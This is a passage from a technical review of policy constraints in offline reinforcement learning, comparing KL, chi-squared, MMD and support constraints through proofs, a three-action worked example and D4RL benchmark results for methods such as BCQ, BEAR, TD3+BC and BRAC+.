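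Repeated improvement could do harm in two ways. Policies further from the data are harder to evaluate, even for a newly trained Q-function. A learner that reuses the same data and Q-function can also exploit the same errors repeatedly. To separate these effects, Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies at many points during iterative training on HalfCheetah, and trained a new Q-function for each one on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The squared error of the new estimates tended to increase with the KL divergence between the saved policy and the behaviour policy, so distance alone made evaluation harder. But the new estimates did not share the upward bias of the Q-function used in training, which came from repeatedly optimising against the same estimates.

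A gridworld illustrates this. It has one good state, which always gives a reward of 1, and many bad states, whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A bad state with a single recorded reward will look better than the good state about 7% of the time, so with many bad states, a few such errors are likely. Each round of policy improvement then steers the policy further towards these overestimated states, as if they carried an extra reward.

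One-step improvement succeeded while the copied Atari agent collapsed, although both learned the values of the policy that produced their data. The main difference is that the Atari agent could choose any action, including ones it had barely seen, while the KL penalty kept the one-step policy close to π_b. This explanation is an inference, because the tasks and algorithms also differ and the comparison is not controlled. But it fits both results, and suggests that the policy still needs a constraint even when improvement stops after one step.

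Repeated improvement has advantages when the data cover the environment well, because it passes information about rewards across more states. It did better than the one-step algorithm on random data from HalfCheetah and Hopper, although all the scores on random data were low. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium data from HalfCheetah, a surprisingly small share of medium data was enough for the one-step algorithm to overtake the iterative one. They have no general theory of when each algorithm does better.

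Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, studied a different kind of additional step, which changes the policy without re-estimating its values. They started from TD3+BC, which trains an actor to choose actions with high Q-values and penalises the squared distance from the recorded actions. Their version trains a chain of up to four actors. The first stays near the recorded actions and supplies the actions used in Bellman backups. Each later actor stays near the one before it, and only the last acts after training.

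Across nine D4RL tasks, the chain helped most when the constraint was fairly loose. In that range, TD3+BC averaged 41.9 and the chain of four averaged 79.9. With tighter constraints, TD3+BC averaged 66.6 and the chain averaged 69.1.

Much of this gain seems to come from more cautious backups. Choi and colleagues divide the total step size equally among the actors, so the first of four may move only a quarter as far as the TD3+BC actor. In the looser range, the final actor scored 9.1 points higher than the first, which puts the first at about 71, already 29 points above TD3+BC. In tests at five step sizes, the first actor's actions were closer to the recorded ones than the TD3+BC actor's were, while the final actor's were further away. A policy can therefore act further from the data and still earn more, if the actions in its backups stay close to the data. However, Choi and colleagues did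 not establish that the chain's Q-function was more accurate, and keeping every later actor near the first, instead of near its predecessor, worked about as well on average.

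## What KL and support constraints permit, by proof and by calculation

A KL penalty and a support constraint both keep a policy near its data, but they can lead to different actions even with the same data and value estimates. With one state and a few actions, simple algebra gives the policy that each produces.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let Q̂(a) be the estimated value of action a in some state. The penalised objective is

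Σ_a π(a) Q̂(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log [π(a) / π_b(a)]

Now define a candidate policy

π*(a) = π_b(a) exp(Q̂(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_b(a) exp(Q̂(a)/λ) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q̂(a) = λ log [π*(a)/π_b(a)] + λ log Z. Putting this in place of Q̂ turns the objective into

λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimum for RLHF in the same form, with the reward r(x,y) in place of Q̂ and π_ref in place of π_b.

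The KL penalty therefore multiplies each action's probability in the data by a factor that grows exponentially with its estimated value. Each extra point of estimated value multiplies an action's probability relative to the others by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 7.4 at λ = 0.5. A very large λ gives a policy close to π_b, and a very small one gives a policy that nearly always chooses the action with the highest estimate among those with nonzero probability in the data.

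Under a support constraint, the best policy always takes the action with the highest estimate among those with π_b(a) ≥ ε. The data probabilities affect only which actions pass the threshold.

### The rules applied to three actions

Suppose a state has three actions, L, R and X, which appear in the data with probabilities 0.899, 0.100 and 0.001. Their estimated values are 0, 1 and 5, and their true values are 0, 1 and −5. The estimates are right for the two common actions, but the estimate for the rare one is too high by 10.

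The table also includes the penalty λ Σ_a π(a)²/π_b(a), which equals λ times the χ² divergence plus a constant.

| Rule | L | R | X | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.681 | 0.206 | 0.112 | −0.36 |
| KL penalty, λ = 3.2 (best) | 0.864 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.108 |
| χ² penalty, λ = 1 | 0.852 | 0.145 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| χ² penalty, λ = 0.0525 (best) | 0 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.714 |
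| Support, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Support, ε = 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

No value of λ makes the KL penalty work well here. R becomes more likely than L only when e^(1/λ) exceeds 8.99, so λ must be below about 0.46. But the estimate for X is 4 points above the estimate for R, so at that λ the ratio of X's probability to R's grows by a factor of 8.99⁴, or about 6,500, and X goes from a hundredth as likely as R to 65 times as likely. A λ large enough to keep X unlikely leaves the policy almost copying the data.

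The χ² penalty gives a different formula:

π(a) = π_b(a) × max(0, (Q̂(a) − m) / 2λ)

where m is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor now rises in a straight line with the estimate. At λ = 0.0525, m is 0, so L drops out entirely and the factor for X is only 5 times the factor for R.

The support rule earns the full 1.0 for any threshold above 0.001 and up to 0.1. Outside that range it does worse than copying, because a higher threshold removes R and a lower one allows X, which the policy then always takes.

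Suppose the estimate for X is 50 instead of 5. Neither penalty then beats copying the data at any λ. A very small departure from the data helps only if the estimates and the true values have a positive covariance, with each action weighted by its probability in the data. That covariance is 0.065 when the estimate for X is 5 and −0.164 when it is 50, turning negative once the estimate passes about 17.8. The support rule with ε = 0.01 still earns 1.0 because it excludes X whatever its estimate.

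These numbers were chosen to make the rules give different results, and they don't show which rule is better in general. If X were really worth 5, the threshold of 0.0005 would yield 5 and the threshold of 0.01 would yield only 1.

Huang and colleagues prove the contrast between exponential and linear growth in general. For rewards between 0 and R_max, a KL penalty can let the ratio π/π_ref reach about exp(R_max/λ). Adding a χ² term with the same weight limits the ratio to 1 + R_max/λ, up to constant factors. With R_max = 1 and λ = 0.1, these expressions equal about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because χ² alone can set a probability to zero, as happened to L, and their training method uses a formula that fails at zero.

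They also describe a case in which the preference data cannot show which of two rare actions is the good one. The reference policy takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each rare action with probability 1/(2n), and one of them is worth 1 and the other 0. The rest of the time, it takes a fourth action worth 0. If neither rare action appears in the data, the reward model may give the score of 1 to the wrong one.

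With n = 10,000 and λ = 1/(2 log n), about 0.054, the KL-penalised policy takes the wrong action half the time, although the reference policy takes it only once in 20,000 responses. Doubling λ reduces this to about 1%, so a well-chosen KL penalty works in this case. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that the penalty can fail at every λ.

### What a limit on KL implies about support

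*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite limit on KL(π‖π_b) is sufficient but not necessary for staying in support. It is sufficient because the KL divergence is infinite if π gives any probability to an action with π_b(a) = 0.

A policy can stay within the support and still exceed any bound M on its KL divergence from the data. If the data contain an action with probability e^(−M−1), a policy that always takes that action has a divergence of M + 1. The same is true of continuous actions. If the data are spread evenly over a range of steering angles, any policy that keeps to that range is within the support. But a policy that keeps to 1% of the range has a divergence of 4.6, one that keeps to 0.01% has a divergence of 9.2, and one that always takes the same angle has an infinite divergence.

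The proposition counts any action with positive probability as supported, so it doesn't carry over to a support constraint with a threshold. In the three-action example, a KL divergence limit of 0.5 lets the policy take X up to 13% of the time, nearly 130 times its frequency in the data. A policy can therefore satisfy a modest KL limit and still rely heavily on an action with almost no data.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a limit on the Wasserstein distance gives even less protection. This distance measures how far actions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the steering angles in the data range from −10 to 10 degrees, a policy that adds 0.1 degrees to every action is only 0.1 degrees away by this measure, but some of its actions fall outside that range. Unless the support includes every possible action, a policy can leave it while staying within any Wasserstein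 limit above zero. Whether this matters depends on how wrong the estimates are just outside the support.

ReFORM constrains the policy without using a distance. It first trains a flow model, a network that gradually turns random noise from a ball of fixed radius into an action, to imitate the data. A second network then learns which noise to supply, and its output cannot leave the ball. Every action is therefore one the flow model could have produced, and there is no penalty weight to tune.

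The guarantee is only as reliable as the imitation model, and it sets no minimum probability for an action. If a small region of the ball maps to a rare action like X, the second network can select that region every time.

### The two directions of KL

Papers on offline reinforcement learning usually call KL(π‖π_b) the reverse KL and KL(π_b‖π) the forward KL. RLHF uses the reverse KL. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, uses the forward KL, according to *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025).

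Limits on reverse and forward KL rule out different policies. Suppose the data contain two actions equally often and never contain a third. A policy that always takes the first action has a reverse KL of 0.69 but an infinite forward KL, because it never takes the second. A policy that takes each recorded action 45% of the time and the missing one 10% of the time has an infinite reverse KL but a forward KL of only 0.11. A limit on the forward KL therefore doesn't prevent a policy from taking actions that never appear in the data.

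The penalised optimum is different too. With the forward KL it is

π(a) = λ π_b(a) / (ν − Q̂(a))

where ν is a number above the highest estimate that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This form assumes that every action has some probability in the data.) No recorded action ever drops to zero, however bad its estimate, but an action with a very high estimate can take most of the probability.

In the three-action example with λ = 1, the policy under the forward KL takes X 79.5% of the time and earns −3.95, compared with −0.36 under the reverse KL. X has a weight of only 0.001 in the forward KL, so most of the penalty for favouring X comes from taking L and R less often. The best λ is about 9.4, which earns 0.100. The reverse KL does only slightly better at the best setting.

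### Two sources of error in BEAR's bound

The three-action example has no later steps. For tasks with many steps, Kumar and colleagues bound how much a learner loses when its backups may use only policies from a chosen set Π. This analysis motivates their algorithm, BEAR. After many rounds of backups, the average gap between the learned policy's value and the best policy's value is at most

[2γ/(1 − γ)²] × C(Π) × E_s[max_{π∈Π} E_{a∼π} δ(s,a)] + α(Π)/(1 − γ)

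(The theorem omits the 2, although it appears in the proof.)

The suboptimality constant α(Π) is the most that a single exact backup can lose because the constraint excludes the best action. If a learner loses α at every step and later losses are discounted by γ, it loses at most α/(1 − γ) in total.

The other term comes from errors in the estimates. Here δ(s,a) is an upper limit on the new error in any round of backups. The expression E_s[max E δ] takes the worst permitted policy in each state and averages over the states in the data. The concentrability coefficient C(Π) measures how much more often permitted policies can visit a state than the data do. For each number of steps k, let c(k) be the largest such ratio for any sequence of k permitted policies. Then

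C(Π) = (1 − γ)² Σ_k k γ^(k−1) c(k)

If every ratio is 1, C(Π) is 1. If a permitted policy can reach a state that the data never visit, C(Π) is infinite.

Raising the support threshold ε removes policies from Π, which can only lower C(Π) and the worst-case error, and can only raise α(Π). In the three-action example, both sources of loss are zero at ε = 0.01. Raising ε to 0.2 removes R and gives a suboptimality of 1. Lowering it to 0.0005 keeps the suboptimality at zero but admits an action whose estimate is off by 10.

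The best threshold also depends on how accurate the estimates are. Take γ = 0.9, which makes the two multipliers 180 and 10. Suppose a strict threshold gives C = 2 and α = 0.1, while a loose one gives C = 4 and α = 0. If the error is 0.01 in both cases, the bound is 4.6 for the strict threshold and 7.2 for the loose one. If the error is 0.001, the bounds are 1.36 and 0.72, and the loose threshold is better.

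The same trade-off appears in the gridworld where Kumar and colleagues plotted how errors spread. The data there mostly lead away from the goal, so restricting backups to the behaviour policy limits the spread but leaves the learner with a poor route. Allowing a broader but still limited set of policies keeps most of the errors out of the states that the data cover well, while still permitting a good route.

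For the support constraint, they also prove that

C(Π_ε) ≤ C(π_b) × [1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f(ε))]

where Π_ε is the set of policies the constraint permits and f(ε) is how often the data visit the least-visited state that those policies can reach. Any policy in Π_ε shares at least ε of its probability with π_b, which limits how far apart the two can drift in one step. The proof adds up that drift over time and divides by f(ε).

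The bound is numerically very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows two state distributions to differ by up to 89, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. It is useful for showing that C stays finite and whether C rises or falls as ε increases.

The looseness reflects a real problem, because rare actions compound. In a corridor ten steps long, suppose the behaviour policy goes forward 10% of the time and otherwise turns back, which ends the episode. A policy that always goes forward satisfies a support constraint with ε = 0.1 in every state. It always reaches the end, while the behaviour policy gets there once in ten billion attempts. Unless some episodes start further along, the dataset will contain almost no record of the last few states.

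The bound also assumes that δ is small for every permitted action, which is the condition a support constraint most depends on. Kumar and colleagues argue that a large neural network should fit all the actions in the support about equally well, so its errors should depend more on whether an action appears in the data than on how often it appears. They add that dividing each squared error by π_b(a|s) would in theory remove the dependence on frequency, but this reweighting did not help much when they tried it in BEAR.

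The copied Atari agent played badly even though every action appeared in its data at least occasionally, which is evidence against the assumption. If rarely recorded actions have larger errors, a density constraint has the advantage of discouraging a policy from relying on them too much, which the bound does not account for.

### One penalty weight for every state

A driving dataset may show nearly everyone stopping at a red light but a wide range of behaviour when merging onto a motorway. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a density constraint with a single weight λ is a poor fit for such data. The KL formula lets the policy move further from the data in states where the estimated values of actions differ more, but λ is the same whether those estimates are based on a wide range of recorded actions or almost none.

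They tested this in a maze with narrow hallways, where the trajectories in the data consistently head towards the goal, and wide rooms, where the trajectories wander. A good policy has to copy the data in the hallways and ignore most of it in the rooms. Two methods they class as density constraints, AWR and CQL, got stuck in the rooms, even after they tuned each one by running it in the maze. With weaker constraints, the policies hit the hallway walls instead.

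Singh and colleagues measure the unevenness with a quantity they call differential concentrability. Let D(s) be the divergence between π and π_b in state s, and μ(s) the share of the data from that state. Draw two states, s₁ and s₂, from those the policy visits. The measure is

E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²]

Suppose there are two states, each with half the data and half the policy's visits. The measure is 0 if the divergence is 2 in both states, but 1.62 if the divergence is 2 in one and 0.02 in the other, even though the policy is then closer to the data overall.

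The theorem concerns how much the learned policy can improve on π_b when there is a limit on how much worse than π_b it may turn out to be. When differential concentrability is high, staying within that limit requires a large penalty weight, which leaves little room for improvement even with the best possible choice of weight.

Their remedy keeps the density constraint but holds the policy close to a reweighted distribution of the recorded actions, in which common but poor actions have lower probability in each state. In the three-action example, an ideal reweighting would move all of L's probability to R, and a policy that always took R would then incur no penalty. Reweighting can't give probability to an action that has none, so the result is approximately a support constraint. In the maze, this version succeeded 80% of the time.

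The theorem also implies that density constraints can do well when differential concentrability is low. Singh and colleagues find that it is low in the standard D4RL datasets, and suggest this is one reason density constraints have beaten support constraints there.

### Density, support and sample constraints

Mao and colleagues divide existing methods into density, support and sample constraints. A sample constraint limits Bellman backups to actions that appear in the dataset for the given state.

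These types can include both methods that constrain a policy and methods that regularise its values. CQL regularises values, but Mao and colleagues count it as a density constraint because it lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises those of recorded ones. According to Singh and colleagues, one round of CQL lowers an action's value by an amount proportional to π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1. The average reduction over the policy's actions is proportional to the χ² divergence.

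The classification is not always clear. Mao and colleagues list BCQ as a support constraint, but Kumar and colleagues describe it as implicitly matching the data's distribution and say this makes it too restrictive.

For density constraints, Mao and colleagues prove a ceiling on improvement. If either direction of KL is at most 2κ, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the policy's expected return exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most

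2 R_max √κ / (1 − γ)²

A policy tied closely to poor data therefore stays poor, even if the data contain excellent actions. But the ceiling is too high to matter in most practical settings. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 20,000√κ, while no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the ceiling is informative only when κ is below 0.000025. It is also the same for both directions of KL, so it can't be used to explain the difference between them.

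Under a sample constraint, an algorithm never needs the value of an unrecorded action, but it can't find a good action that lies between two recorded ones. This is a serious restriction when actions are continuous, because a dataset rarely contains the same state twice.

### Estimating the support from finite data

The support rule in the three-action example used the exact value of π_b, which a learner usually doesn't have. R makes up a tenth of the behaviour policy's actions, but ten records of the state would not include it 35% of the time. With 100 records, X has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once. A single appearance gives it a recorded frequency of 0.01, which meets the threshold of 0.01 although its true probability is 0.001.

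When states and actions are continuous, the learner has to estimate the support from records of similar states, and most methods do this by training a model of π_b. A poor model can put the support in the wrong place. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1, each half the time. The best-fitting normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is 0.40 at 0, which is straight ahead, and 0.24 at ±1, so any density threshold that admits the two recorded actions also admits driving into the obstacle.

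More flexible models, such as diffusion models, can represent a distribution with two separate peaks, but they take more computation and still make errors. BEAR instead uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to roughly approximate the support constraint.

Mao and colleagues propose to skip the model and allow any action within a distance d of a recorded one. They prove that, with enough records of the same state, there is a high probability that every allowed action is within d of the support and every action in the support is within d of an allowed one. The number of records the proof requires is proportional to (2/d)^k times a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of action dimensions. Ignoring that factor and the constant, a distance of 0.2 requires 10 records for one dimension and a million for six.

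The proof also assumes that every part of the support has some minimum coverage. The constant depends on the least-covered part, so rare actions raise the requirement further.

When the dataset has only one recorded action for a state, the allowed set is a small region around that action, which may be a small part of the true support. In practice, Mao and colleagues vary the size of the region, making it wider around recorded actions that seem poor and narrower around those that seem good.

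They also show, for an idealised model of very wide networks, that a Q-function's estimate can't change much between a recorded action and a similar one. This limits how far optimisation can inflate the similar action's estimate above the recorded action's. The true value can still drop sharply between similar actions, for example where a slightly wider turn takes a car off the road.

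## Benchmark comparisons of policy-constraint methods

In the three-action example, the behaviour policy and true values were known. Algorithms for simulated robots have access to neither, and each combines an approximate constraint with many other choices, such as how many critics to train and how to set the penalty weight. A benchmark score reflects all of these together, so it is hard to tell how much the constraint contributes.

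### Tasks, datasets and normalised scores

Most comparisons use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which HalfCheetah, Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant earn rewards mainly for moving forward. Early papers each used their own datasets and reported raw returns. From 2020, D4RL provided shared datasets. Its "medium-expert" data combine equal amounts of experience from a partly trained policy and an expert. Its "medium-replay" data contain all the experience a learner stored before it reached a set level of performance. D4RL also includes AntMaze, where the Ant must navigate a maze. OGBench is a newer collection of navigation and manipulation tasks.

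D4RL papers report a normalised score:

100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

If a random policy earns 20 and the expert earns 3,220, a return of 1,620 scores 50. A policy that does worse than random scores below 0, and one that beats the expert scores above 100.

The score does not show how much an algorithm improved on its data. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) reports 111.2 for its own method, but behaviour cloning, which only imitates the data, scores 111.9. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Singh and colleagues report only 52.5 for behaviour cloning on the Hopper dataset of the same name. On Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, they report 107.5 for it, while *BRAC+* reports 6.4. The papers probably used different versions of D4RL, so the older scores are best compared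 only with others in the same table.

### BCQ

BCQ, the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, approximates the batch constraint by choosing among generated actions. Training works as follows:

1. Fit a variational autoencoder to the dataset. This is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses a recorded action into a few random numbers, and a decoder turns such numbers, together with the state, back into an action.
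2. For a recorded next state s′, draw several candidate actions from the decoder.
3. Let a perturbation network adjust each candidate by at most Φ, in whichever direction raises its estimated value.
4. Estimate the value of each candidate with two critics. Give the lower estimate a weight of 0.75 and the higher one 0.25, and use the best result in the Bellman backup.
5. Move both critics towards this target and repeat.

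The weighting in step 4 favours actions on which the critics agree. Estimates of 6 and 10 for one action give a weighted value of 7, while estimates of 7.4 and 7.6 for another give 7.45, so BCQ ranks the second action higher even though its average estimate is lower. Critics tend to disagree more where there is little data.

BCQ imitates the data when it has one candidate action and Φ = 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when it has unlimited candidates and no limit on Φ. The published setting is Φ = 0.05, which is small for actions that range from −1 to 1.

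Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether BCQ could separate good actions from bad ones in noisy data. The data were 100,000 steps collected by an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while behaviour cloning and standard reinforcement learning did poorly. On clean expert data, behaviour cloning was the best method.

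### BEAR

BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, also uses several critics and a weighted minimum, but it trains an actor and limits the actor's average MMD from the data to 0.05. The dataset usually has only one action per state, too few to measure MMD, so BEAR fits a model of the behaviour policy and compares a few actions from that model with a few from the actor.

BEAR enforces its MMD limit of 0.05 with dual gradient descent, which alternates between two updates. One update changes the actor to increase its estimated value minus λ × (MMD − 0.05). The other raises λ if the average MMD is above 0.05 and lowers it if the average is below. λ therefore keeps growing while the actor exceeds the limit, up to a cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When the trained policy acts, it samples several actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

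On data from partly trained policies, BEAR did much better than BCQ, which often performed about as well as behaviour cloning. BEAR also learned from both random and near-optimal data, while BCQ did poorly on random data.

### AWR, AWAC and TD3+BC

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), introduced in 2019, turns the formula for the KL-penalised optimum into a form of imitation. The advantage A(s,a) is how much better an action is than the average action in that state. Replacing the value with the advantage leaves the formula's result unchanged, because it subtracts the same amount from every action in the state. The target policy is then proportional to π_b(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ). AWR approximates it by maximising this sum over the recorded pairs:

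Σ exp(A(s,a)/λ) log π(a|s)

The recorded actions already appear in proportion to π_b, so AWR needs no separate model of the behaviour policy. With λ = 1, AWR weights a recorded action with an advantage of 2 about 55 times as heavily as one with an advantage of −2.

AWR calculates advantages from recorded returns. AWAC, a 2020 variant, calculates them with a critic trained with Bellman backups, so the critic's targets can include estimates for actions outside the data.

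TD3+BC (2021) makes a smaller change to an existing algorithm. It trains the actor of TD3 to maximise

Q(s,π(s)) − λ(π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. It also divides the Q-values by their average size, so that one λ can work for tasks with different reward scales. Fitting a normal distribution of fixed width by behaviour cloning minimises the same squared distance, so the penalty acts like a forward KL. This is a problem when the data have two peaks. In the steering example, where drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1, the average squared distance is 2 for a policy that always steers to +1 but only 1 for a policy that drives straight into the obstacle.

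Singh and colleagues list scores for these methods on six D4RL datasets, three medium-replay and three medium-expert. TD3+BC averages 81 and AWAC 46. Behaviour cloning averages 49 when trained on all the trajectories, but 82 when trained on only the 10% with the highest returns. A high score on these datasets may therefore require little more than finding and copying the good trajectories.

### The conflict over KL and MMD

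Kumar and colleagues expected a KL constraint to be more restrictive than MMD because it also limits the proportions of actions within the support. They replaced MMD with KL in BEAR and trained both versions on data from partly trained policies. The KL version worked well on HalfCheetah but failed badly on Hopper and Walker2d, where its Q-values tended to diverge. Dual gradient descent was always unstable with KL in these two tasks, so they searched extensively by hand for a good multiplier. The tuned KL version still got lower returns than the MMD version.

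Later the same year, Wu, Tucker and Nachum reached a different conclusion in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework, BRAC, is an actor-critic algorithm with interchangeable parts, so they could replace one divergence with another and leave the rest unchanged.

"Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning" (Wu et al., 2019) compares policy penalties based on MMD, the Wasserstein distance and two estimates of KL divergence. The experiments use five datasets for each of four MuJoCo tasks, collected by a partly trained policy with different amounts of added noise. Each variant was tuned separately on each task for the best average return, over six actor learning rates and five penalty strengths. None of the four penalties was consistently better or worse than the others.

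This table averages their reported returns over the five datasets. "Policy" stands for policy regularisation and "value" for a value penalty.

| Task | Partly trained policy | BCQ | BEAR | MMD, policy | KL, policy | MMD, value | KL, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,781 | 2,015 | 2,412 | 2,233 | 2,684 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 5,559 | 5,326 | 6,168 | 6,074 | 6,300 | 6,169 |
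| Hopper | 1,202 | 1,603 | 1,476 | 1,902 | 2,040 | 2,036 | 2,389 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 1,959 | 2,536 | 2,857 | 2,860 | 3,090 | 3,096 |

MMD did somewhat better on Ant and HalfCheetah, KL did better on Hopper, and the two were almost equal on Walker2d. These results contradict Kumar and colleagues most directly on Hopper and Walker2d, the two tasks where they found KL worse.

The choice of divergence often mattered less than the other parts of the algorithm. BEAR uses the same distance measure as the simpler MMD versions, but its average was lower than theirs in every task. Its Hopper average, though, includes a zero on the dataset without noise. On the other four Hopper datasets, BEAR averaged 1,845, compared with 1,794 for MMD with the policy penalty and 1,972 for MMD with the value penalty.

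### Tuning, architecture and data

Tuning is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Wu and colleagues warn that reusing MMD's best settings for KL can make KL wrongly look worse. They searched weights from 3 to 300 for MMD and from 0.1 to 10 for KL because the two penalties have very different scales. Kumar and colleagues tuned the multiplier for KL, but they don't mention tuning the actor's learning rate separately for it, which Wu and colleagues found had a large effect.

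Another difference is that BEAR uses four critics and mixes their lowest and highest estimates, while most of Wu and colleagues' experiments use two and take the lower estimate. When Wu and colleagues tested these choices separately, four critics were only slightly better than two, and taking the lower estimate was slightly better than mixing except on Hopper. Neither choice seems to matter enough to explain why KL failed in BEAR, but they tested both with MMD, and the effects could be larger with KL.

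KL also did better than MMD on Wu and colleagues' datasets without added noise, which are the closest to those of Kumar and colleagues, so the noise does not explain the disagreement either. With the penalty on the policy alone, the returns on Hopper were 2,574 for KL and 2,334 for MMD, and the returns on Walker2d were 2,744 for KL and 2,670 for MMD.

Wu and colleagues chose the best of 30 settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a hospital with only treatment records could not do. They also found that the learned Q-values were a poor guide to the best settings, even when the values had not diverged. In their tests, KL and MMD were about equally sensitive to the settings, so the instability that Kumar and colleagues found may come from combining KL with an automatically adjusted weight rather than from KL itself.

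The tasks also limit the comparison. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise in a policy mostly leads a robot to different states and adds little variety to the actions recorded in any one state. If so, these datasets contain few cases where KL and support constraints would lead to different actions. They briefly tried divergences designed to match supports and saw no clear benefit, but they expect the distinction could matter in smaller state spaces or in contextual bandits, where each episode is a single decision. RLHF is a contextual bandit if the whole response counts as one action.

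### Whether MMD enforces a support constraint

Even if MMD had clearly performed best, this would be evidence for support constraints only if BEAR's MMD limit had kept its policies within the support. Wu and colleagues found that with the recommended limit of 0.05, the penalty weight λ kept rising during training, which implies that the policy almost never met the limit. In practice, BEAR was applying a large penalty for distance from the behavior policy, and a fixed penalty weight worked slightly better.

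Exact MMD with a suitable kernel is zero only when two distributions are identical, so it measures more than support. Kumar and colleagues' argument that MMD can constrain support therefore depends on using few samples. They drew between one and ten actions from a normal distribution and compared them with the same number from a uniform distribution over roughly the same range. The estimated MMD was slightly lower than for two sets drawn from the normal distribution. With so few samples, minimizing MMD does not force a policy to match the shape of the data's distribution. BEAR also performed slightly but consistently better with four samples than with ten.

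This shows that MMD can tolerate different proportions within the support, but a support constraint must also exclude actions outside it. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna argue that MMD can fail to exclude them when the data have two peaks. They calculated the MMD between such data and a narrow policy at different positions, and it was lowest when the policy was between the peaks, where there are almost no data.

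The steering example illustrates this with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/40), one of the widths that Kumar and colleagues tried. The exact MMD from the data is 0.042 for a policy that always drives straight ahead and 0.218 for a policy that always steers to +1. A limit of 0.05 would therefore allow the first policy, which hits the obstacle, and forbid the second, which is safe.

Using five samples from each distribution does not help. The average squared MMD is then 0.011 for driving straight ahead into the obstacle, 0.019 for copying the data exactly and 0.057 for always steering to +1. All three exceed the squared limit of 0.0025, so even a copy of the behaviour policy would usually fail the test, and driving straight ahead still receives the smallest penalty.

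The result depends heavily on the kernel. With a Laplacian kernel, exp(−|a − b|/20), driving straight and always steering to +1 have almost the same exact squared MMD, 0.050 and 0.048. The constraint no longer favours driving straight into the obstacle, but it barely discourages it.

BEAR adds another source of error by modelling the behaviour policy as a normal distribution squashed to fit the permitted range. This model can misplace the support of two-peaked data, as the fitted normal distribution did in the steering example.

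### KL with a fixed entropy

*BRAC+* uses a KL constraint but also fixes the policy's entropy H(π), which measures how spread out its actions are. The reason follows from the definition of KL:

KL(π‖π_b) = −H(π) − E_π[log π_b(a)]

If the policy's entropy H(π) is fixed, an upper limit on KL sets a lower limit on the average log-probability of the policy's actions under the data distribution. The policy then can't choose rarer actions and still meet the limit by raising its entropy.

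Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna count a policy as in-distribution if the average of π_b(a) over its actions exceeds a threshold. This condition is much weaker than excluding every rare action. In the three-action example, a policy that takes L 95% of the time and X 5% of the time takes X 50 times as often as it appears in the data, but its average is 0.85, higher than the behaviour policy's own 0.82.

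*BRAC+* compares KL with MMD on six D4RL datasets. The two performed about equally well on Hopper's random and medium-replay data, and KL was slightly better on medium data from Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On medium-expert data from Walker2d and HalfCheetah, KL was far better, and MMD did no better than behaviour cloning. The paper suggests this is because mixing data from a medium policy and an expert gave the data distribution two peaks.

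This result is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found, and it has a similar weakness. The appendix gives only one set of divergence thresholds, with none specific to MMD, so the settings may favour KL. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

The published D4RL scores do not settle the matter:

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | BEAR | BRAC, policy | BRAC, value | BRAC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
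| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 46.3 | 48.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 59.1 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 77.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 52.1 | 32.7 | 31.1 | 39.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 53.4 | 44.2 | 41.9 | 79.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 6.4 | 40.1 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 102.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 96.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 111.2 |

BEAR scores higher than BRAC on both Hopper datasets and lower on both Walker2d datasets. On Hopper's medium-expert data, BRAC scores below 2, while *BRAC+*, with its KL constraint, scores 111.2. A KL constraint can work well on this dataset, so BRAC's failure must have another cause. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna attribute the improvement to how they calculate KL. BRAC estimates the divergence from random samples, which is noisy, while *BRAC+* calculates an upper bound on it directly.

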